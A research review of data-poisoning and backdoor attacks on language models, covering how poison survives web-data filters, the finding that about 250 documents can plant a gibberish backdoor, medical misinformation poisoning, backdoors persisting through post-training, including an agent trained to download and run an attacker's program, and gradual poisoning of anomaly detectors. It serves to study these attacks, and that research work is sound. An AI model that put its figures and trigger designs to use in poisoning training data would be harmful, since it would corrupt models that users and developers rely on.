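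They also tested poison from three published attacks known to work, which target a film-review classifier, a code-completion model and a chatbot's safety training. The researchers paired each poisoned example with its clean original, and the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. In some tests the poisoned versions survived more often, because the attack had replaced a chatbot's short refusal with a longer, fluent answer. These attacks were designed for smaller, specialised datasets that would not normally go through a web-text pipeline, so the result shows only that the filters don't detect such poison when it reaches them.

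Both studies found that planted material passes at roughly the same rate as ordinary material of the same kind (5.5% against 7.2% for pages with comments, and 93.6% against 95.0% for code). Their headline figures are not comparable because HALFLIFE's 0.13% is for a random page, which an attacker may not be able to write on, whereas Zhang and colleagues start with a page that a tool has already generated in full. HALFLIFE's 5.5% is the closest equivalent to Zhang and colleagues' survival rates.

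The studies also differ in how much the attacker controls. An attacker who only posts comments can't change the rest of the page, which probably explains why rewriting the comments didn't help. One who runs the whole site can also change the layout, and rebuilding the tarpit with a different layout raised the share of its pages that survived from less than half to nearly all.

Zhang and colleagues checked one of their estimates against FineWeb, a dataset that developers use. Common Crawl archived pages from the Nepenthes maze in 2025, and FineWeb draws on those crawls. The researchers' copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages. Two of the crawls had captured 36 maze pages, so about one should have reached the FineWeb data from those crawls. The researchers searched that data and found exactly one.

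## How many poisoned documents does it take?

Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 surviving documents from an experiment reported in October 2025. Before then, researchers usually described an attack by its poison rate. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining dataset. If an attacker always needed a share like that, large models would be safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Under that rule, a model with 13 billion weights would need 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to poison 0.1% of them, or 260 million tokens.

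The 2024 experiment couldn't show whether the share of poisoned text mattered or the total amount. It used the same amount of text for models of every size, so a fixed share was also a fixed amount of poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two by adding the same number of poisoned documents to datasets of very different sizes. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

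### The pretraining experiment

The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on the usual 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. This made eight combinations of model and dataset, with 6 billion to 260 billion tokens each. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained each version three times with different random seeds, which produced 72 models.

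The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Researchers can detect this backdoor while pretraining is still running. A backdoor that makes a model obey dangerous requests would have been harder to study, because researchers can detect it only after safety training. Before then, the model will continue a dangerous request even without the trigger.

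To do so, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

*perplexity* = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each token in turn. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Random text has a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50.

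With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded in every combination of model and dataset, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. It also succeeded with 500 documents, but not with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For comparison, the table shows how many documents of that length would make up 0.1% of the data.

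| Weights | Training tokens | Documents in 0.1% of the tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The researchers tested 100 and 250 poisoned documents but nothing in between, so the final results alone can't rule out that the required number changes within that range as models grow. But they also measured the backdoor throughout training. Halfway through a run with 500 poisoned documents, every model had processed about 250 of them, along with very different amounts of clean text. In all the models, the backdoor started working at a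 similar point in training, so any change in the required number is probably small.

### Other behaviours and other mixtures

Gibberish is a crude target, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training from a halfway copy of the 6.9-billion-weight model in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies from many points in training. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poison rates had processed far more clean text by then.

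Another test used three copies of Pythia, taken from about a quarter of the way through training, from the middle and from just before the end. Each was then trained only on poisoned data. With the same learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, all three acquired the backdoor after four batches. The amount of clean text they had trained on earlier made no visible difference.

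A model adjusts its weights after processing each batch of samples, and in these runs a batch held 1,024. The researchers poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, with poison making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. How often the poisoned batches came hardly mattered, but when each one held more poison, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, and that packing the poison together wastes some of it. The four batches that were all poison fit this explanation, since they held 4,096 samples. An outsider who plants text on the web can't choose its place in the training order, but a few hundred documents in a large shuffled dataset will mostly land in different batches anyway, which is the most efficient arrangement for the attacker if the researchers are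 right.

The poison also left ordinary performance almost unchanged. On seven standard tests, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

Fine-tuning let the researchers test a more dangerous behaviour, training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, and they filled the rest of the dataset with harmless instructions. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that made the model switch languages reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

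From the Llama results, they derived an equation for the attack success rate, where *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset:

*success rate* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the attacker needs only three or four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that many other equations would fit the same range. Their equation for GPT-3.5 Turbo also gives 32 to 37 examples for 80% success, but the attack took 50 to 90 in practice. The equations are therefore better evidence that the required number grows slowly than of what that number is.

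That number also depends on how the developer trains the model. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. For Llama, the attack worked best with the poison spread evenly through the data. When all the poison came at the end, 100 examples were enough but 20 were not, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. "Near-constant" therefore means the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data if the rest of the training stays the same.

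### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger dataset dilutes the poison, but the larger model that goes with it can learn from fewer examples. For the second effect, they cite 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues on language models in general, and a 2024 study in which Bowen and colleagues concluded that larger models are easier to poison.

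Their own experiments give this explanation only limited support. If a large model's efficiency were making up for strong dilution, adding clean data without enlarging the model should weaken the attack. The researchers trained the 600-million-weight model on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and the attack was about equally effective each time. The results were much the same for Pythia and the fine-tuned models, which also stayed the same size while the amount of clean data changed. Dilution seems to have had little effect, so there was little for efficiency to offset.

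The experiments don't show a clear advantage for larger models either. When trained on similar amounts of text, the 600-million-weight model (24 billion tokens, its largest dataset) and the 2-billion-weight model (20 billion tokens, its smallest) were about equally easy to poison. Souly and colleagues write only that size may make poisoning more effective, provided that extra clean data weakens the attack at least slightly.

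A simpler explanation may be that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger. They give the model almost no examples of a different response to it, so adding more of them does little to cancel the effect of the poisoned documents, although long training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. The fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, so poisoned examples always made up half of the harmful requests. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the attack would have needed more poisoned examples if the developer had added thousands of extra refusals.

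### What the experiments leave open

The main test trained models to produce gibberish, which would annoy users but do little harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with a backdoor that makes an agent leak data. It concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant such a complex behaviour in a leading model. Souly and colleagues also tested two more specific behaviours, switching languages and obeying harmful requests, but they tested the first by resuming the training of an existing model and the second only in fine-tuning. They leave open whether complicated behaviours need more examples.

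The experiments didn't include a model of frontier size. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights, which is about 40 times the largest run in both data and weights. At that scale, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the tokens. The experiments covered a roughly fortyfold range of dataset sizes, so applying the result to such a model assumes that the pattern holds over another fortyfold increase. It may well hold, but 250 is not a measured threshold for a model that large. The leading models may also be mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and none of the models in the pretraining experiment had that design.

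Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. On the web, an attacker would have to plant many more than 250 to get that many through the curation pipeline, and documents that end in random tokens may get through less often than the comments Graf and colleagues tested. Still, if the required number stays fixed, a larger crawl helps the attacker by offering more places to plant documents. The image attack by Carlini and colleagues also succeeded with few examples, 1,000 for each target, but they didn't vary the size of the dataset.

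### A theory with two regimes

A backdoor is a narrow change to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, instead asked how much worse a model gets at ordinary text as its poison rate rises. They trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with poison, either gibberish or French translations, and compared each with a clean model that had the same size and training. They measured the damage as a relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

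*Δ* = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The damage *Δ* roughly followed a power law, *Δ* ≈ *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the share of poisoned tokens and *C* is a constant. The exponent *a* changed with model size and training length and was generally not a whole number.

That was unexpected, because a simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. Training brings a model close to a minimum of its error, where the error curves upward like the bottom of a bowl. A little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to *ε*, and the error rises with the square of that distance, so doubling the poison should quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the error changes smoothly with the poison rate and the clean model sits exactly at a minimum. A fractional exponent must therefore have another cause.

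A possible explanation comes from a model simple enough to solve exactly, a linear regression that estimates *P* separate quantities from *D* examples. Each example carries information about only one quantity. The sizes of clean examples vary greatly, and the chance that one is larger than *t* falls as *t*^(−*q*), so much of the useful information comes from rare, very large examples. A poisoned example gives a wrong answer for its quantity. Before fitting, the method reduces any value above a limit, *τ*, to that limit. A high limit preserves more information from the rare clean examples but lets each poisoned example shift the estimate further, so the best limit is a compromise.

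The result depends on how many examples there are for each quantity. In the table, *A*, *B*, *C* and *K* are constants, and the last three rows leave out some constant factors.

| | Few examples per quantity | Many examples per quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the poison | A few estimates go badly wrong | Every estimate goes slightly wrong |
| Extra error | *Kτ*^(−*q*) + *Cετ*² | (*Aτ*^(1−*q*) + *Bετ*)² |
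| Best limit *τ* | *ε*^(−1/(*q*+2)) | *ε*^(−1/*q*) |
| Error at the best limit | *ε*^(*q*/(*q*+2)) | *ε*^(2−2/*q*) |

When there are only a few examples per quantity, one poisoned example can outweigh all the clean ones. The poison rate then determines how many estimates go wrong, but has little effect on how wrong each one is. When there are many examples per quantity, the clean ones outnumber the poisoned ones for every quantity, and the error in each estimate depends on the ratio between them. For *q* = 2, the error scales with the poison rate to the power 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the error to a tenth and a hundredth, respectively. Simulations matched both predictions.

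Halder and colleagues' model suggests when an attacker needs a fixed number of documents and when a fixed share, though they don't address the question themselves. Suppose the dataset and the number of quantities grow together while the number of poisoned examples and the limit *τ* stay the same. Each poisoned example still spoils the estimate it hits, but the average error falls because there are more estimates. A rare trigger resembles a quantity that clean examples rarely touch, so its effect could depend on the number of poisoned documents, while the AI model's general quality depends on their share.

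This is only an analogy, because poison in the regression affects quantities at random, whereas an attacker aims it at one behaviour. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and they connect the regression to real language models through assumptions they call hypotheses. The theory can't predict whether a backdoor takes 250 documents or some other number.

### False medical claims

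Someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood about vaccines is targeting a subject that clean data covers well. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on the Pile dataset. They needed no trigger because they wanted models to give harmful answers to ordinary medical prompts.

According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. They then trained six models with 1.3 billion weights, each on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from these articles. Even the lower rate comes to about 157 million tokens, roughly five times the articles' combined length, so the models must have trained on the same articles repeatedly. To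 measure the harm, the researchers read hundreds of passages that the poisoned and clean models wrote.

They then tested much smaller amounts of vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes them as reporting that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with this misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

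The vaccine articles totaled a million tokens, about two and a half times as much poison as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, but they made harmful statements only somewhat more common. The backdoor from the 250 documents reliably turned a model's output into gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

Alber and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training tokens, and they estimated the amount needed for a larger model the same way. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, includes their estimate that Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles. That is 20 times the 2,000 articles needed for a model trained on a twentieth of the data. The estimate assumes that the share matters; if the number of articles mattered instead, 2,000 would still be enough. The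 researchers didn't test the estimate on Llama 2.

The assumption is reasonable for this kind of attack, because false articles compete with accurate text on the same subject. Kowatek gives an average of well over 200,000 mentions in the Pile for each of the study's 60 medical topics. Most of the medical terms come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, which outsiders can't easily alter. A larger dataset would normally contain more accurate text about vaccines, so an attacker would need more false articles to have the same effect. The effect would then probably depend on the false articles' share of the text about vaccines, not of the whole dataset. It should also take fewer false articles to mislead a model about an obscure drug than about vaccines, since specific drug names were among the rarest terms the researchers counted.

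The results at different poison rates don't show whether the number of false articles or their share of the data mattered, because the two fell together. According to Kowatek, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when vaccine misinformation made up 0.01% of the data, and more than 7% were harmful at 0.001%, with a tenth as many false articles. Harm fell much less than the amount of poison, although some of these answers may be errors that a clean model would also make. A clearer test would keep the 2,000 false articles and enlarge the rest of the dataset, once with text on unrelated subjects and once with accurate text about vaccines.

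## Does poison from pretraining survive the later stages of training?

Most estimates of how much poison an attack needs come from models tested straight after pretraining. But people usually use assistants and agents that have also been through post-training, mostly on data that outsiders can't easily reach. An attack through web pages matters to these users only if the planted behaviour survives post-training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls this survival "persistence", and uses the same word for poison that withstands deliberate defences or carries over to new tasks.

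Post-training can erase a planted behaviour if the training examples contradict that behaviour. Each example makes one answer more likely and others less likely, so thousands of refusals should weaken a tendency to obey dangerous requests. Examples that cover unrelated subjects or lack a backdoor's trigger may have little effect on the planted behaviour.

Post-training can also hide a behaviour without erasing it. A model trained to answer in a chat format may stop favouring a brand in its answers but still favour it when continuing ordinary text. Post-training can expose poison too. A pretrained model may have learned a false rule about which command to run, but it can't act on the rule until a developer trains it to run commands. A change in the attack success rate after post-training therefore doesn't prove that the poison itself became weaker or stronger.

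### The first direct test

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to poison language models during pretraining and then test them after post-training. Earlier researchers had planted backdoors during fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), for example, found that safety training did not remove such a backdoor, but someone who can only edit web pages could not have planted it.

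Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, 0.1% of the tokens were poison, scattered at random. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing models. The researchers avoided the format used in their own post-training because an outsider wouldn't know it. They then fine-tuned each model on helpful and safe answers and gave it preference training on the same datasets.

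The researchers planted four behaviours, each in separate models. A trigger set off three of them: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt and obeying harmful requests. The fourth, which had no trigger, was favouring one product over a competitor or getting a factual comparison wrong, such as whether Mont Blanc is higher than Everest.

The gibberish survived best. After all the post-training, up to 100% of the answers were still gibberish when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as normally as clean ones. The trigger also still made the models repeat their prompts, which an attacker could use to steal a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, it extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written request did from clean models. The false preferences also persisted on questions that were not in the poisoned data.

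After post-training, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests no more often than clean ones did, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. But the trigger still changed the output, often making it incoherent, and the researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. The only answer they print from before post-training is already rambling, so safety training may have removed a behaviour the models had never learned properly.

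The experiment shows what effect the poison still had after post-training, but not how much of the effect was lost. Pretrained models don't reliably hold a conversation, so the researchers measured the attacks only after fine-tuning, though they gave a few sample answers from before. They called an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from a clean one.

They tried smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% of the training data as at 0.1%, and clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens. That is more than twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a similar backdoor. That backdoor might also survive post-training, but Souly and colleagues tested for it only in pretrained models.

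### Clean training after the poison

After a model processes a poisoned document early in pretraining, it trains on a great deal of clean text. To test the effect of this clean text, Souly and colleagues used the backdoor that makes Pythia switch from English to German. They trained the model on a mix of clean and poisoned text until the trigger worked almost every time, then on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more batches. The attack success rate fell slowly.

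In another run, they gave a nearly finished copy of Pythia five batches of pure poison and then let it complete its original pretraining. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training:

*success rate* ≈ *a* − *b* × log *t*

Here *t* is the number of clean batches, and *a* and *b* are constants. Under this pattern, going from 100 to 200 clean batches weakens the backdoor about as much as going from 400 to 800. The run had only about 1,000 batches left, though, and the learning rate was near its lowest, so each batch changed the weights very little. Clean text earlier in pretraining might weaken a backdoor faster.

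Further training on clean text also made the backdoor harder to notice. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch language. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger still worked in many cases.

The backdoor faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had distributed the poison among the training batches, although every mixture initially produced a success rate near 100%. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 batches. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. The results do show that a backdoor's initial success rate does not reliably predict how long it will last.

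Enough fine-tuning on unrelated examples can remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted their harmful-request backdoor in Llama at the start of fine-tuning, then continued training it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the attack almost never worked.

Examples that contradict the behaviour work much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 questions, teaching it to answer in English even when the question was in German. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, whether or not they had first trained the model to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the same backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. Developers can use this method only against behaviour they expect. They know that people will ask for dangerous help, but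 they have no reason to train a model against an unusual response to a trigger they have never heard of.

Some poison survives clean fine-tuning. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on a poisoned set of reasoning examples and then on an equally large clean set, with three passes through each. The attack still worked. The researchers believe the model learned the poisoned pattern as a concept and not just as a surface habit, but the clean training may have been too short to remove it. As in the Llama experiment, the poison came from fine-tuning data, so the result is only indirect evidence about poison from the web.

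### Brand preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues measured the same effect before and after fine-tuning, so we can calculate how much of it survived. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights to favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model learned one of these biases from 40 short, hand-written questions and answers. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, without preference training or reinforcement learning.

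Clean models preferred the attacker's brand a little over half the time on 20 new pairs of sentences with the brand names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate when it imitated a chat between a user and an assistant. Poison rates are given as a share of tokens.

| Weights | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After | Share left | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After | Share left |
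|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

At the higher poison rate, the pretrained models shifted by about 20 points whatever their size, but fine-tuning removed more of the shift in the larger ones. The smallest model kept 40% of it, while the two largest kept under 15%. At lower poison rates, the largest models also lost most of the shift, though sometimes a smaller share of it. With 0.01% poison, the two largest kept about 15% and 18%.

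The effects that remained in the largest models are too small to interpret with confidence. At 1.3 billion weights, the shift after fine-tuning was 2.6 points with 0.1% poison and 2.3 points with 0.001%. Each preference had only 20 test pairs, so shifts this small could be partly noise.

Some of the lost effect may also be hidden, because Graf and colleagues tested the pretrained models in the format of the poison but the fine-tuned ones in their own chat format. A preference tied to the original wording could have remained in the weights without showing up in the second test. Poison without speaker labels lost the most, shifting the two largest models by 17 to 18 points before fine-tuning and by almost nothing afterwards.

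### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The clean post-training data consisted of about 150,000 examples for fine-tuning, safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

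The backdoor made an agent write a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again. Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, in which case the attacker would not need to do anything once the agent was in use.

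They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which the trigger appeared and the assistant replied with the harmful command, much like the poison Zhang and colleagues had used. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes about a software change, which stated that the trigger called for the command. The declarations worked far better. The table gives success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

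| Weights | File path, at least one success in 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers emphasise the rates for 32 attempts because many users may give a deployed agent the same kind of request, and the attacker needs only one success. For a user who makes one request, the single-attempt rate is the relevant one. If every request to every model had the same chance *p* of setting off the backdoor, the chance of at least one success would be:

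*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^32

For the file path in the 1.7-billion-weight models, *p* is 10.9%, which would give about a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts. The actual rate was 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain requests and training runs. Across runs at this size, the rate of success in 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Post-training made this backdoor easier to trigger. Before fine-tuning, the largest models wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts for 30.2% of the requests with the file path. After fine-tuning, the rate was 92.0%, and preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained models had not yet learned the chat format used in the requests. The poisoned agents almost never wrote the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary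 tasks.

Less poison weakened the attack sharply. With the rare string in a 4-billion-weight model, the success rate in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, and a single attempt succeeded 0.07% of the time. The researchers trained one model per rate and attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise.

They used even less poison in five runs with 250 documents each, spread over the three sizes and both triggers. The poison rate was as low as 0.00005%, and the backdoor never worked after post-training. So 250 documents, which had been enough to produce gibberish, were not enough for this more specific action, at least after post-training.

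### Why one effect faded and the other grew

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Graf and colleagues measured how much of the poison's effect remained after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues measured how often the finished agent misbehaved. The brand preferences were about equally strong in pretrained models of every size, at least at the highest poison rate, so the larger models must have lost more of them in fine-tuning. The agents have no comparable starting point, because the pretrained models could hardly express the backdoor. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training, but they haven't tested this. The larger models may instead have learned the association better in the first place.

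The two final effects still moved in opposite directions as model size increased, but some possible reasons can be ruled out. Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts exaggerates the danger of a single request, but it did not create the upward trend, because single-attempt success rates also rose with model size. The amount of poison does not explain the difference either. Hu and colleagues gave every model size the same amount. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training text, so the largest received about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, but its preference still faded more. The two studies' ranges of model size also overlap, so the trend does not simply reverse above some size.

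The design of the poison affects how much survives. When the file path was the trigger, attacks on the largest agents had a success rate of 92.7% in 32 attempts with declarations, compared with 3.2% with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues think that declarations teach a belief the model can apply in many situations, while demonstrations teach a response that later chat training easily replaces. They compared only the results of the two designs, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Their declarations also covered thousands of topics in 50 styles, while Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 short texts many thousands of times in the training data for their largest models.

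But design alone doesn't explain the opposite trends. The weak effect of the demonstrations also grew with model size, from 0.0% to 3.2%, and the brand preferences faded in all three formats Graf and colleagues tried. Neither group tested its own kind of poison with the other's behaviour.

Another possible reason is that post-training affects the two behaviours differently. A brand preference has no trigger, so any example in which an assistant compares products or gives a balanced answer might weaken it. The agents' post-training data did not contain the trigger, and they learned from it to write commands, which the backdoor requires. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia to answer in English, examples that contradicted the backdoor almost eliminated it, which supports the general idea. But Graf and colleagues used only one fine-tuning recipe, so they could not tell which examples, if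 any, had weakened the preferences. The same recipe might also change a larger model more, since larger models tend to learn more from each example, but none of these studies tested that.

Zhang and colleagues planted preferences for the same three brands, among many others, and these persisted in models with up to 7 billion weights, with no clear effect of size. Among their backdoors, only the one that repeated the prompt became clearly stronger in larger models. These results do not support a general rule that preferences fade and backdoors strengthen as models get larger. However, each of their models learned 100 different comparisons from about 4,000 questions and answers, and went through different fine-tuning followed by preference training. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

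The growth of the agent backdoor with model size is also less certain than the main results suggest. Because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, the smallest processed about 167 tokens per weight and the largest only 25. Halder and colleagues found that the relation between poison rate and general damage changes during training, so the amount of training may matter as well as model size.

Hu and colleagues' additional runs include a fairer comparison, in which each model size trained on about 25 tokens per weight, with the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents. The success rate in 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These figures don't show steady growth, but with one run per size and such large differences between runs, they can't establish a different trend.

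Hu and colleagues nevertheless expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, which would be a long extrapolation from three small models. Many developers also add a stage of training on higher-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this stage would affect poison. To find out, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check which of them still work in the finished model.

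## How can a model that keeps learning be poisoned little by little?

An attacker who poisons pretraining data gets one chance to influence a model, but continual learning gives the attacker another chance at every update. Each update can also change what the system will accept next, so the attacker can use many small steps to reach a result that the system would have rejected as a single change.

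### A detector that updates its own average

A detector that protects a web server might convert each incoming request into a list of numbers, called a reading, so that similar requests have readings that lie close together. The detector accepts a reading if it lies within a distance *r* of the average of past accepted readings, and raises an alarm otherwise. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector includes each newly accepted reading in the average.

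Suppose an attacker wants to send a harmful request that lies 4*r* from the average. The detector would reject it, so the attacker first sends harmless requests, each exactly *r* from the current average in the direction of the harmful one. The detector accepts each of them and its average moves slightly, so the next one can lie slightly further out. Once the average has moved by 3*r*, the harmful request is within *r* of it and the detector accepts it.

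Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved that this is the attacker's best strategy against a detector of this kind and calculated how many readings it takes. If the detector starts with *n* readings and keeps its whole history, the first attack reading moves the average by about *r*/*n*, and each later one moves it less because the history has grown. After *i* attack readings, the total is approximately:

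*shift* = *r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

To move the average by *D* times *r*, the attacker therefore needs about *n*(*e*^*D* − 1) readings. With 1,000 past readings and a target shift of 3*r*, the attacker needs about 19,000.

A detector that keeps every reading also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes, so operators may prefer a fixed-size window, in which each new reading replaces an old one. Each attack reading then moves the average by *r*/*n*, however many came before it, so the attacker needs only *nD* readings, or 3,000 in the example.

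The figure of 3,000 applies if the detector removes a random reading each time, or subtracts one reading's worth of the current average. Many systems would drop the oldest reading instead. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent, but it can help the attacker. The oldest readings are all honest at first, so the window loses honest readings as fast as it gains false ones, and about 1,700 attack readings are enough. Dropping the old reading most similar to the new one keeps the window varied, but in simulations the average still moved at a steady rate, and for data with many dimensions it moved faster than under the simpler rules.

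| What the detector keeps | Readings for a shift of 3*r* | Readings for a shift of 0.18*r* |
|---|---|---|
| All history, starting with 1,000 readings | 19,000 | 197 |
| The equivalent of 1,000 readings, removing a random or average one | 3,000 | 180 |
| The latest 1,000 readings | 1,700 | 166 |

The last column matters because real attacks may need only a small shift. For 20 kinds of web attack that Kloft and Laskov tested, the shift needed was between 0.06*r* and 0.18*r*. At such short distances, keeping the whole history adds hardly any protection.

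### When honest readings keep arriving

These calculations assume that every new reading comes from the attacker. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the readings and honest users supply the rest. Attack readings push the average outwards by *r*/*n* each. Honest readings pull it back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. The average stops moving when the two effects balance:

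*ν* × *r* = (1 − *ν*) × *shift*

The shift therefore levels off near *rν*/(1 − *ν*), however long the attack lasts. An attacker who sends 10% of the readings can move the average by about 0.11*r*, and one who sends half can move it by *r*. To move it by 3*r*, the attacker would have to send more than 75%. At 80%, the shift would reach 3*r* after about 6,900 readings, about 5,500 of them the attacker's.

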